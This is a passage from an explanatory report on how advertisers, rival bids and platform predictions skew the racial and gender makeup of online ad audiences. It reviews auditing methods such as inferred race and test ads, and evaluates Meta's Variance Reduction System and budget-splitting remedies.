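It's more useful to ask what would happen if only one thing changed. If Meta dropped its prediction and rivals kept bidding as they do, the Black share would rise from 54.3% to 60%. Paired ads measure this kind of effect, since both ads run in the real market. If rivals stopped bidding more in B and Meta kept its prediction, the share would fall to 46.7%. If the hospital bid $20 everywhere, it would win every auction with or without the prediction, and the share would be 50%. The advertiser, the market and the platform may each be able to remove most of a skew, so their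 shares of blame could add up to far more than 100%.

The 4.3-point shift in the example combines a market effect about twice as large with a prediction effect in the opposite direction. An audience close to the baseline can therefore still reflect large effects that partly cancel out.

Prices don't separate the market's part from the platform's either, because the platform's predictions affect what an advertiser pays. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), which measured political leaning and not race, tested ads that looked identical to users but that Facebook's software classified as partisan. Reaching the same number of people in the same audience cost up to 1.5 times as much when the ad's classification didn't match the audience's politics. If the hospital finds that Black users cost more to reach, rivals may be bidding more for them, or Meta may expect them to respond less to the hospital's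 ad.

### What paired ads have in common

Comparing paired ads can't measure the market's effect, because rival bids shift both audiences alike. It also misses anything the platform does to both ads. Suppose Meta's software expected Black users to respond less to every job ad. Ads for nursing assistants and laboratory technicians would both reach fewer Black users, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the pattern. Comparing a job ad with a neutral ad that isn't about a job would be more likely to reveal it.

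### When auditors have to guess race

Where voter records don't state race, auditors can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG combines the racial mix of people who share a voter's surname with the racial mix of the area where the voter lives, and produces a probability for each race. An auditor might then put everyone with at least a 50% probability of being Black on the list of Black voters.

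*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, tests how accurately the method infers race for 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race is on record. Of the people it labelled Black, only about half were Black, while about 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. It was more accurate for people it labelled white, of whom 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

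These errors can shrink a gap of about seven percentage points to two. Suppose an ad reaches 8.7% of the Black people and 11.3% of the white people it targets, while a neutral ad reaches 10% of each. With recorded race and lists of equal size, the audiences are 43.5% and 50% Black, a gap of 6.5 points. With guessed race, the "Black" list is half Black and the "white" list is 14% Black, so their true Black shares differ by about 35 points instead of 100. The measured gap shrinks to about a third of its size, or 2.2 points. This calculation counts the few people of other races as white. If each ad reaches about 2,000 people, Z falls from 4.1 to 1.4.

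The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of error always shrinks a real gap. It doesn't create a gap on average where none exists, because the mislabelled people affect both ads equally. A gap measured using guessed race is therefore probably larger in reality.

The proof assumes that delivery depends on a person's true race and not on the surname and address BISG uses to guess it, which may not hold. BISG tends to mislabel white people who live in mostly Black areas. If rivals bid less in those areas, or Meta's software treats neighbours as similar, these people may see the same ads as their Black neighbours. The mislabelling would then hide less of the gap than the proof implies, and could make a difference between neighbourhoods look like a difference between races. The researchers defend the assumption because Meta's delivery software uses detailed records of behaviour,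 which probably track true race more closely than surnames and addresses do. They leave the alternative for future work.

They also propose a correction for auditors who know the method's error rates. With those rates, the numbers of people an ad reached on the two lists are enough to calculate how often the ad reaches people in general and how strongly it favours one group. The auditor then estimates how many viewers were really Black or white and repeats the significance test.

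In simulations with 10,000 people on the combined lists, the uncorrected test missed true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 percentage points that the corrected test found. Larger audiences and a stricter labelling rule each narrowed the range of gaps that the uncorrected test missed. Requiring a 70% probability, for example, cut the share of white people on the "Black" list from 47% to 38%. But a stricter rule leaves out people whose race is hard to infer from their names and addresses, so the auditor studies a less typical group.

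The researchers tested the correction only on simulated ads. It accounts for average error but not for random variation in that error. Scaling up a measured gap also scales up any part of it that is due to chance, so the corrected test may find skew too often. If a result becomes significant only after the correction, the auditor should repeat the test with a larger audience.

### People who drop out of the figures

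Some viewers have no usable label. Google sorts users into male, female and unknown, and Corpus and Koenecke left out the unknown group when they calculated gender skew for the state agency's ads. They cite research suggesting that people without a label are more likely to be non-binary or to be poor, since poorer people leave fewer traces online.

Viewers with no gender label can change the result by more than the measured skew. Suppose 55% of the labelled viewers are men, but 30% of all viewers have no label. If all the unlabelled viewers were women, men would make up 38.5% of the whole audience. If they were all men, the figure would be 68.5%. Both extremes are unlikely, so Corpus and Koenecke simulated more plausible cases, in which the unlabelled viewers were evenly split, resembled the labelled viewers, or were 58% male, an outside marketing firm's estimate. An auditor can do the same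 to check whether a finding holds under each assumption.

In the North Carolina tests, about 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, which makes the figures on race similarly uncertain. If 60% of the remaining viewers were Black, the share among all viewers could be anywhere from 54% to 64%.

The voter lists also leave out whole groups. Ali and colleagues targeted only people whose records gave their race as Black or white, who made up 93% of the voters in their data. The study therefore didn't measure how Facebook delivered the ads to Asian users, and it provides very little evidence about Hispanic users.

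### Learning from ads that others run

Researchers can also study ads that real advertisers paid for. They avoid the artificial choices of an experiment this way, but lose control over the budget, objective and timing.

Large platforms publish searchable ad libraries, but these are of little use for studying job ads. According to *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023), Facebook's library didn't show a job ad's budget, its objective or how many people it reached, and it included the ad only while it was active. Researchers could see which people employers pictured in their ads but not who saw the ads.

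Platforms disclose more about political ads than about other ads. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) used the ad libraries of Facebook, Google and TikTok and found that political ads cost more to show to people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than to people in between. Prices also varied by state. These differences, which concern age and state rather than race, could come from rival bids or from the platforms' predictions. The study concludes that the libraries don't contain enough information to understand how political advertisers used the platforms.

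Audience figures alone don't show whether the advertiser, the market or the platform caused a skew. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) cites a finding that, during Germany's 2021 federal election, Facebook and Instagram ads by the populist party Alternative für Deutschland reached considerably more men than ads by non-populist parties did. The party may have targeted men, Meta's software may have predicted that men would respond, or the party's bids may have been too low to win auctions for women's views.

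To separate targeting from delivery, researchers need to know whom the advertiser asked for. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* got this information from a panel of 132 users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on a computer. It also collected Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations, which show the advertiser's targeting choices. About 21% of the ads had only the default targeting, which covers all US adults, so demographic differences in who saw these ads can't be due to targeting.

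The study assigns responsibility by comparing all ads with untargeted ones. Clickbait's share of all ads was 1.3 percentage points higher for Black participants than for white participants. Among untargeted ads the gap was 1.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and the study concludes that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. That conclusion is too firm, because there were far fewer untargeted ads and the plausible range ran from 2 points lower for Black participants to 4 points higher. The platform may have produced as large a gap among untargeted ads as the overall figure suggests, but the panel was too small to tell.

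The researchers also had no data on budgets or rival bids. A panel can separate the advertiser's targeting from everything that happens afterwards, but separating the market's part from the platform's takes an experiment.

### What auditors get to see

Some of these problems would disappear if auditors could see the auctions. Imana and colleagues explain in their study of college ads that outsiders get only totals, such as the number of people an ad reached in each region. They don't get the scores that measure how relevant an ad is to a user or how valuable the user is to the advertiser.

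Even the official reviewer of Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department sees little more. The reviewer is the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta chose and pays with the department's consent, according to a 2025 evaluation by Imana and colleagues. Every four months, Meta gives Guidehouse data on each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The data include the ad's impressions by gender and estimated race, the same breakdown for the eligible audience, and the gap that Meta calculated between the two. Meta alters the data slightly to protect users' privacy.

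The reviewer can check Meta's arithmetic and whether enough ads met the agreed targets. But it has no access to Meta's internal data, receives no cost data and runs no test ads. It can therefore confirm the size of a gap, if Meta's data are accurate, but can't trace it to rival bids, budgets or predictions. Imana and colleagues suggest adding test ads to such reviews. The research group AlgorithmWatch has called for "adversarial audits" that don't depend on Meta.

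An auditor with access to auction scores could also separate the three parts by recalculating who would have won each auction under different conditions. This would require the hospital's bid, Meta's estimated action rate, the quality score and the highest competing total value for every auction the hospital entered. If the auditor replaced Meta's estimate for each person with the ad's average, any change in the audience would show the effect of the prediction. Replacing rivals' offers in District B with offers like those in District A would show the effect of the market, and raising the hospital's bid would show the effect of its budget. Meta could protect users' privacy by running the calculations itself and releasing only totals for each group, but outsiders would then have to trust its work or check it with test ads.

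Recalculating old auctions works best for small changes. If the hospital had won many more auctions in the morning, it would have run out of money sooner or bid less in the afternoon, and the losing advertisers would have had more to spend on other people. The records don't include the bids those advertisers would have made.

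## Whether the price of attention differs by race and neighbourhood

Rival bids can skew an ad's audience by race only if rivals bid more, on average, for one racial group than for another. For gender, Lambrecht and Tucker found some evidence that women cost more to reach than men, as did Corpus and Koenecke. Neither result establishes a price difference by race, and retailers' reasons for paying extra to reach women don't predict whether Black or white users will cost more. There is much less evidence on how prices differ by race.

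### What a click cost on Facebook in 2017

*Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice* (Matthew, Miller and Tucker, 2024) provides a fairly direct comparison. At the time, Facebook let advertisers target African American, Asian American or Hispanic groups by "ethnic affinity". It inferred this affinity from the content users liked, posted and engaged with, rather than asking them their race.

For a week in August 2017, the researchers advertised a website that helps people find careers in the US government. They ran separate campaigns for each affinity group and for users with none of the three affinities, whom they treated as white. The ads looked the same, the objective was clicks, and all the targeted users were in their twenties.

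| Affinity of users | Average cost per click |
|---|---|
| None | $1.29 |
| African American | $1.54 |
| Asian American and Hispanic, combined | $1.58 |

The paper states the African American average, and the other two can be calculated from its averages for combined groups. After adjusting for population and region, a click from a user with African American affinity cost 24.5 cents more than one from a user with no affinity, give or take about 14 cents. If rival bids caused this gap, an advertiser bidding the same amount for everyone would reach too few Black users. In the two-district example, by contrast, the mostly Black district was cheaper.

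However, the gap wasn't specific to African American affinity. Clicks from users with African American affinity cost only 5 cents more than clicks from all other users combined, including the Asian American and Hispanic groups, and that difference could easily be chance.

Like the bids Facebook recommended for men and women, these are prices per click, so they could differ because of click rates alone. If ads cost $2 per thousand impressions for both groups, click rates of 0.155% and 0.130% would produce the $1.29 and $1.54 in the table. The prices also come only from combinations of market, day, age group and gender with at least one click, which for African American affinity was 291 of 5,376.

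Sehgal and Svirsky also calculated a price difference, but it was between the people pictured in ads rather than the people who saw them. Photos of darker-skinned wedding models needed about 12% more spending to get the same number of likes. The difference reflects how viewers responded to the photos, so it can't show whether Black viewers cost more to reach.

### Affinity, audience size and time online

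Facebook's affinity labels were a poor guide to race in at least one city. In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) ran Facebook ads inviting residents of Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, to vote on how their city should spend part of its budget, then asked voters about their race. When they targeted African American affinity in Durham, only 21% of the people who voted and completed the survey were African American, compared with 37% of the city's population. When they instead uploaded a list of African American registered voters, 69% were. The survey missed people who saw the ad but didn't vote, but the result is still a reason not to treat the 2017 prices as prices for Black users in general.

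In Greensboro, the researchers ran one campaign for African American registered voters and another for all other registered voters. One campaign produced more than six times as many votes per dollar as the other. Votes per dollar depends on how many people clicked on the ad and went on to vote, as well as on the price of the ads, so the difference doesn't show that either group cost more to reach.

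Another of their tests shows how the effect of audience size on price can be mistaken for an effect of race. They first ran one campaign for the full list of African American voters with about $100 a day, then split the list at random into quarters and ran four campaigns with $25 a day each. The average cost per click rose. It fell back when they returned to the full list, so the rise wasn't due to people tiring of the ad. Everyone on these lists was African American, so race can't explain the difference. A minority group may therefore look expensive partly because it is a smaller audience. But the 2017 campaigns covered the whole country, where audience size may matter less than in one city.

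The price of attention depends on supply as well as demand. Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets*, tested a theory of this with data from television and social media. In the theory, an outlet has less power to charge a high price for reaching someone who also uses competing outlets, because advertisers can reach that person elsewhere. According to a summary by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, groups who watch less cost more per impression. Its examples are young men on television and older people on streaming services, not racial groups. If the theory also holds for race, each group could be cheaper to reach on outlets where it spends more time, so which group costs more could vary between outlets.

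Differences in ad costs by language provide some evidence relevant to Hispanic audiences. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied Google Search ads for a service that helps Californians apply for food stamps. In San Diego County, each application cost 3.8 times as much through Spanish ads as through English ones when Google aimed for as many applications as possible. When Google aimed for a target cost per application instead, the ratio was 1.4.

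These figures also depend on how many people finished the form, and they group Hispanic residents who search in English with other English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because fewer people search for food stamps in Spanish. Google may also, they say, have misjudged the quality of Spanish ads or set its minimum prices badly. Any of these could produce the gap without a rival bidding more for Spanish speakers.

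### How neighbourhoods turn a price gap into a racial gap

Advertisers may also vary their bids by location. A gym might pay more to reach people who live near its branches. If Black and white people live in different neighbourhoods, bids like these can skew other advertisers' audiences by race.

The Black share of an ad's audience is the average of the districts' Black shares, weighted by the impressions the ad won in each. The hospital won 800 impressions in District A and 400 in District B. The table holds those counts fixed and varies only where people live.

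| Black share of District A | Black share of District B | Black share of audience |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 55% | 45% | 51.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

For two districts with equal numbers of impressions on offer, the skew is:

**Skew = ½ × (Black share of A − Black share of B) × (wins in A − wins in B) ÷ total wins**

In the original example, the skew is ½ × 60 points × 400 ÷ 1,200, or 10 points. If the districts were 55% and 45% Black, the same prices would produce a skew of 1.7 points. Because the formula multiplies the two differences, there is no skew if the districts have the same racial mix or if the hospital wins equally often in both.

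With many districts, the skew equals the covariance between win rates and Black shares (a measure of whether they rise and fall together) divided by the average win rate. A city can have very expensive and very cheap districts without any racial skew if the mix of mostly Black and mostly white districts is the same in both groups.

Segregation doesn't have this effect if rivals bid on individuals. Suppose the hospital wins 80% of auctions for white users and 40% of auctions for Black users in every district. If half the impressions on offer are for Black users, its audience will be one third Black, however segregated the city is.

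### What ZIP-code studies can show

Chang, Bui and McIlwain (2021), in *Targeted Ads and/as Racial Discrimination*, looked for racial patterns in New York search results. They used data from Semrush, a marketing company that estimates how visible websites are in Google searches in each area. For the search "college scholarships", they collected the 80 to 120 leading sites in each of 202 ZIP codes. For each site, they then took the 20 ZIP codes where it was most visible and added up the residents by race.

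| Area | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, all residents | 45% | 19% | 12% |
| New York City, these three groups only | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Top ZIP codes for the City University of New York (CUNY) | 37% | 42% | 19% |
| Top ZIP codes for landmark.edu | 71% | 6% | 21% |
| Top ZIP codes for hope.edu | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The paper compares the colleges' figures with the first row and concludes that CUNY's ads reached Black audiences at more than twice the expected rate. But each college's figures add up to nearly 100%, so they appear to leave out other racial groups, whereas the city's add up to only 76%. The second row corrects for this. With that correction, the Black share in CUNY's top ZIP codes is about 1.7 times the city's, and the white share in hope.edu's is lower than the city's, not slightly higher as the paper reports.

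The corrected differences are still large enough to suggest that people in different neighbourhoods see different colleges when they search for scholarships. The method found no differences for the search "covid-19", where the same sites appeared equally in every ZIP code.

Yet these data can't show whether attention costs more in Black neighbourhoods. CUNY might be prominent in the Bronx because it bids more there, which would make the Bronx more expensive for other advertisers, or because its rivals bid less there, which would make it cheaper. Chang and colleagues recognise that marketing budgets or local incomes could explain the pattern. Some of the sites may not have bid at all. For example, the Phoenix Public Library's site is among the most visible in Black ZIP codes, but a library in Arizona has little reason to buy ads in New York.

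*Targeted Ads*, a fuller report by the same researchers (Bui, Chang and McIlwain, 2022), lists prices by search phrase. A click cost $1.90 for "college scholarships" and $27.14 for "online degree programs". The report gives only one price per phrase, so prices can't be compared across neighbourhoods.

Payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at high interest, are a useful test because critics accuse them of seeking out Black borrowers. In *Algorithmic Discrimination*, McIlwain (2023) used Semrush data on 57 search phrases to compare the ten US ZIP codes with the highest Black shares and the ten with the highest white shares. He found 45 sites that advertised only in the Black ZIP codes and 76 that advertised only in the white ones. CashNetUSA, which he calls a predatory lender, advertised only in the Black ZIP codes, while Chase, Capital One and TD Bank advertised only in the white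 ones.

Advertisers competed for an average of four phrases in the Black ZIP codes and three in the white ones, which McIlwain interprets as a greater effort to reach Black users. More competition could make those users more expensive to reach, but his data contain fewer entries for Black ZIP codes (513) than for white ones (629). Multiplying entries by phrases gives about 2,050 and 1,890, a difference that could come entirely from rounding the averages. The study includes no bids or prices. Its ZIP codes are also scattered across the country, so a regional business might appear in only one group because of where it operates.

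### Profiles that followed the geography of slavery

Competing advertisers' bids can differ by race even when they don't use race or location, if they are based on behaviour. A company might pay more to reach people who resemble its existing customers, and Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook's tools for finding similar people largely reproduced the racial makeup of the original list. How closely such bids follow race depends on how well online behaviour predicts it, which Matthew and colleagues found varied across the US.

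The researchers compared states where slavery was legal in 1861 with the rest of the country. Ads aimed at users with Facebook's "African American affinity" label reached more people in the former slave states, relative to the local Black population. Facebook's own estimates of audience size, collected in 2019, showed the same pattern. In the former slave states, the estimated number of users in their twenties with the label was 34% higher than the Black population of that age. Elsewhere it was 12% lower. Facebook's estimates for all users matched the census in both parts of the country. By these counts, at least a quarter of the users with the label in former slave states were not Black.

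Lower prices don't explain the extra reach, because clicks from these users weren't significantly cheaper in former slave states. Nor do differences in income, education or unemployment. The pattern disappeared only when the researchers accounted for the Black share of the local population. They suggest that larger Black communities share more distinctive interests, which makes their members easier for software to identify. The page of WaveBuilder, a hair-care brand, was 212 times as popular with young men in the African American affinity group as with Facebook users overall. Pages for Champs Sports and Irish Spring soap also strongly predicted membership in the group, though few people would think to remove them from a dataset to hide race.

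The link with slavery may therefore reflect where Black Americans live today. The researchers can't fully separate the two, because only former slave states had markets that were more than 20% Black.

This implies that the racial price gap could vary by region when bids are based on behaviour. In an invented example, a rival bids extra for people whose behaviour resembles that of its mostly Black customers. Its software flags 80% of Black users in Alabama but 50% in Oregon, and no white users in either state. The hospital wins 40% of auctions when the rival bids extra and 80% when it doesn't. The hospital therefore wins 48% of auctions for Black users in Alabama and 60% in Oregon, compared with 80% for white users in both. If half the available impressions in each state are for Black users, the hospital's audience is 37.5% Black in Alabama and 43% Black in Oregon.

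A single national price would hide that difference. The rival would also pay extra for any white users its software mistook for likely customers. Matthew and colleagues studied Facebook's labels, not advertisers' bids, so their work shows how such a gap could arise but not that it has. Facebook has since withdrawn the ethnic-affinity categories, but the behaviour behind them remains.

### A test that would measure the gap

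Researchers could test the premise directly by measuring how often the same bid wins auctions for Black and white users. They could upload separate lists of Black and white voters, equal in size and matched by age, gender and ZIP code. They would then run the same neutral ad for both groups at the same time, with views as the objective. The ad shouldn't be for housing, a job or credit, because Meta adjusts the audiences of those ads.

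The researchers would repeat the test with several bid caps, including one high enough to win nearly every auction, and a budget large enough that Meta didn't lower the bids to make it last. Suppose they win 10,000 impressions from the Black list and 8,000 from the white list at the highest cap, and 5,000 and 5,600 at a cap of $8 CPM. The win rates at $8 are about 50% and 70%. Dividing by the impressions won at the highest cap corrects for differences in how many people on each list have accounts and use them. Average prices alone might not show the gap, just as they didn't when the hospital paid the same $4 in both districts.

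Matching voters by ZIP code would separate advertisers' bids on individuals from the effect of neighbourhood. If the researchers then repeated the test with voters drawn at random from the whole city, any change in the racial price gap would show how much neighbourhoods contributed to it.

Researchers could also adapt the lists that Imana and colleagues used in their college tests, with 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from different regions. Facebook gave Matthew and colleagues costs for each media market, so researchers could use such a list to find what an advertiser paid for each group. They would also have to run a reversed list, with the regions swapped. Suppose a thousand impressions cost $9 for Black voters in Charlotte and $10 for white voters in Raleigh, but $12 for Black voters in Raleigh and $7 for white voters in Charlotte. Black voters would appear to cost $1 less to reach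 on the first list and $5 more on the reversed list. Averaged over both lists, they cost $2 more.

Recorded race matters here as well, because lists based on guessed race, with the error rates in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, would make that $2 gap look like about 70 cents.

Researchers could compare the price per thousand listeners or viewers for radio and television programmes whose audiences differ in race but are similar in age, income and time spent with the station. Lenders, colleges and gambling companies could provide more direct evidence by disclosing their bids in each district.

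Researchers would need to repeat each of these tests with several unrelated ads, because the price of reaching a group also depends on the ad, as *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) notes of political advertising. If reaching Black users cost more for all of the ads, other advertisers' bids would be a likelier explanation than Meta's predictions about any one ad.

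## Whether the skew can be corrected, and at whose cost

In the two-district market, the hospital's single bid of $8 CPM won 800 impressions in District A and 400 in District B for $4.80. To split the same 1,200 impressions equally between the districts, the hospital would have to bid $6 in A and $12 in B. This would cost $1.80 in A and $3.60 in B, for a total of $5.40, which is 60 cents (12.5%) more. If neither the hospital nor the platform pays the difference, fewer people see the ad.

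One simple remedy is for the hospital to split its budget between separate campaigns for each district. If it gives each district $2.40, it wins about 693 impressions in A and 490 in B, because impressions cost more in B. The audience is then 55% Black, so equal budgets remove only about half of the skew.

The hospital could then move money to B. If prices stayed the same, giving B 59% of the budget would equalise the audiences. But each extra impression in B costs more than the last, so with this split the hospital wins 630 impressions in A and 530 in B, and the audience is still about 53% Black. The hospital has to give B two thirds of the budget to win the same number in each district, about 566. An advertiser who can't see rival bids has to find that split by trial and error.

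### Meta's Variance Reduction System

A platform can do the balancing itself. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), a product of its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, adjusts bids for housing, job and credit ads while they run. Imana and colleagues set out the three quantities it uses:

**Eligible ratio = impressions of any ad seen by one group ÷ impressions of any ad seen by everyone eligible**

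**Delivery ratio = this ad's impressions to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions**

**Variance = ½ × the sum of the gaps between the two ratios, over all groups**

The eligible ratio covers the past thirty days. "Variance" here means a gap between two distributions, which is different from its usual meaning in statistics. In an invented example with Meta's four racial categories:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap |
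|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| White | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The gaps add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced impression counts twice, as an excess for one group and a shortfall for another. Ten of every hundred impressions would have to go to a different group to match the baseline.

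To reduce the variance, VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that varies by viewer. When the hospital beat the shoe shop by 2.4 cents to 1.9, a multiplier of 0.7 on the hospital's bid would have cut its total value to 1.8 cents, and the shoe shop would have won. For another viewer, a multiplier of 1.2 would raise the hospital's total value to 2.8 cents, enough to beat a rival offer of 2.6.

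According to Meta's technical papers, as Imana and colleagues summarise them, the software chooses the direction of each adjustment using the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, without receiving the viewer's race or gender. It has learned from past ads which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance. Meta still has to estimate race to measure the variance, which it does from surnames and ZIP codes. It adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, but hasn't published how much. Advertisers don't learn what multipliers VRS applied or how these changed their costs.

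The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must have a low variance in each four-month period:

| Required variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

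An ad with a million impressions counts the same towards these targets as an ad with a thousand, so Meta could meet them by correcting small ads and leaving large ones alone. To estimate what share of impressions could go uncorrected, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81% target for race lets 19% of ads miss the threshold, and the largest 19% of the political ads accounted for 78.9% of impressions. The estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size as political ads do, and it isn't evidence that Meta favours large advertisers. The researchers suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

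The targets also treat race and gender separately. Suppose an ad gets 50 impressions from Black men and 50 from white women, and the baseline is half Black and half female. The variance is zero for both race and gender, although no Black women saw the ad. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a critique published by the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that VRS does not protect against this combined discrimination, or against discrimination on other grounds such as disability and national origin.

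### What VRS did to real ads

Outsiders can switch VRS on because advertisers can declare an ordinary ad as a housing ad. Imana and colleagues ran identical copies of six ads with and without the declaration. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare those. They tested race and gender separately on three audiences for each ad, which made 36 pairs. Each ad in a pair ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with clicks as the objective, and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

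In all 18 race tests, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. In 15 of the 18 gender tests, the variance was already below 5% without VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of all their VRS ads. This is partly circular, since ads with VRS will tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 45% male, has some independent support. The researchers had uploaded balanced lists, and Meta matched a larger proportion of the white voters and the women to accounts, so the matched accounts were 43% Black and 45% male. The effect on the hair-product ad is also clear without any baseline, since its audience was 60% to 65% Black without VRS and 43% to 44% Black with it.

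Across the 36 pairs, correcting the skew with VRS reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because each ad had the same budget, so reaching fewer people meant paying more for each. A loss of this kind is to be expected from the two-district market, where balancing the audience by district on a fixed budget lowers the number of impressions from 1,200 to 1,131.

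The two versions of each ad ran on separate lists so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Other advertisers' bids could have differed between the lists, although the researchers drew the lists at random and repeated every test three times. They also left out the reversed lists they had used in earlier audits, which makes the racial mix of any one audience less certain but matters less when comparing the same ad with and without VRS.

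Meta applies VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, and the settlement's targets don't cover them. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as a job ad or a credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to its audience without VRS than to its audience as a housing ad. The variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads. The researchers tested only this ad in these categories, on three audiences, so the test doesn't show how VRS treats job and credit ads in general. But the result gives the hospital little reason to assume that VRS will balance the audience for its nursing-assistant ad.

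### Splitting the budget by group

Imana and colleagues also compared VRS with splitting the budget. They replaced one $20 VRS campaign with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They again made 36 comparisons with the same six ads. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

This shows that some of the cost of VRS comes from the way Meta built it, but not that a split achieves the same balance for less. The researchers report reach and cost for the splits but no variance figures, and they warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. In the two-district market, an advertiser wins 1,183 impressions with equal budgets and 1,131 with a balanced audience, so equal budgets look like better value partly because they leave half of the skew in place.

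Corpus and Koenecke tested a split by gender on Google Search with the state agency whose click campaign had leaned male. They measured only gender. Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown gender separately, so a plain split into men and women would exclude these users, many of whom are the people a public service most wants to reach.

The researchers worked around this by excluding one gender at a time. In one cycle, they ran a campaign for women alongside another for men and unknown users. In the other, they ran a campaign for men alongside another for women and unknown users. They alternated the cycles by day and time for six weeks in January and February 2025 so that the campaigns wouldn't compete with each other, and split the budget equally between the campaigns for men and those for women.

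The table shows men's share of impressions among people with a gender label. The brackets show 99% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data.

| Objective | Original campaign | Men and women only | With unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) |
| Conversions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |

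Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unknown users reduced the skew, but the evidence for the click campaign is weak. The share fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and the new interval overlaps the old one and excludes 50%. They calculate that, at the size of the original campaign, the change would bring the ad to about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 under the split that left out unknown users.

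The conversion campaign ended up closer to an even split when it included unknown users, though the intervals overlap here too. Without them, a small lean towards women became a larger lean towards men.

The split controlled spending better than it controlled impressions, because impressions cost more for women. In the click campaigns without unknown users, 49.9% of spending went to reaching men. With unknown users included, men's share was 53.2%. The researchers say this version achieved parity in spending because its interval, 49.5% to 56.8%, contains 50%. But the interval also contains the original campaign's 56.3%, so the data are also consistent with no change.

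Both versions of the split had a higher CPM than the original campaign, and the version limited to men and women had the highest. Including unknown users also narrowed the price gap between men and women. The original campaigns ran from April to November 2024, so the season could explain some of these differences, as could software that was still adjusting to the new campaigns. A longer test that ran the original and split campaigns in the same weeks would separate the effect of the split from these other causes.

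These results are compatible with the Facebook comparison, because a split can be cheaper than VRS and still cost more than doing nothing. Corpus and Koenecke advise advertisers to keep adjusting the budgets as prices become clear. In their click campaign, women's share of the budget would have had to rise to about 52% to equalise impressions, and somewhat further if the price of reaching women rose with the extra spending.

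### Why many advertisers can't split by race

The hospital couldn't lawfully copy the agency's method on Google, let alone extend it to race. The limits on targeting housing, job and credit ads are meant to keep employers and landlords from excluding people, but they also prevent advertisers from correcting a skew. On Facebook, the limits on location targeting also rule out splitting by district.

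US law bars employers from publishing job ads that show a preference for applicants of one race, but Livni Navon and colleagues say it is unclear whether an employer satisfies such rules by bidding equally for everyone or by reaching each group in proportion. Platforms may also refuse well-meant campaigns. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) reports that platforms often reject sets of campaigns aimed at separate groups, for fear of enabling discrimination.

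Advertisers outside the restricted categories would have trouble dividing a budget by race, because Facebook has withdrawn its ethnic-affinity labels and most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Inaccurate labels can also make such a split ineffective. Gelauff and colleagues prove that if a group makes up a smaller share of every campaign's results than of the population, no division of the budget can bring it up to its population share, because the overall result is a weighted average of the campaigns' results. Even if they had spent all their money on the Durham campaign for African American affinity, African Americans would have made up 21% of the results, 16 points below their share of the population.

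The organisers could reach the target by using the campaign built from voter records, where the share of African Americans was 69%. If 15% of the voters brought in by an untargeted campaign were African American, about 41% of all votes would need to come from the voter-record campaign to reach 37% overall. Advertisers can do this only where voter records state race and the platform accepts such lists.

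Balancing several traits at once requires many more campaigns. Four racial groups, two genders and five age bands make 40 combinations, so a $20 budget would leave 50 cents for each. Gelauff and colleagues argue that such small audiences cost more and put people's privacy at risk. They propose an algorithm that groups the combinations into a few larger campaigns and sets a budget for each. In simulations based on their North Carolina data, the algorithm came close to parity for most combinations of race, age and gender at a modest cost per vote. They assume that the platform divides each campaign's spending between the groups in fixed proportions, regardless of the advertiser's other campaigns.

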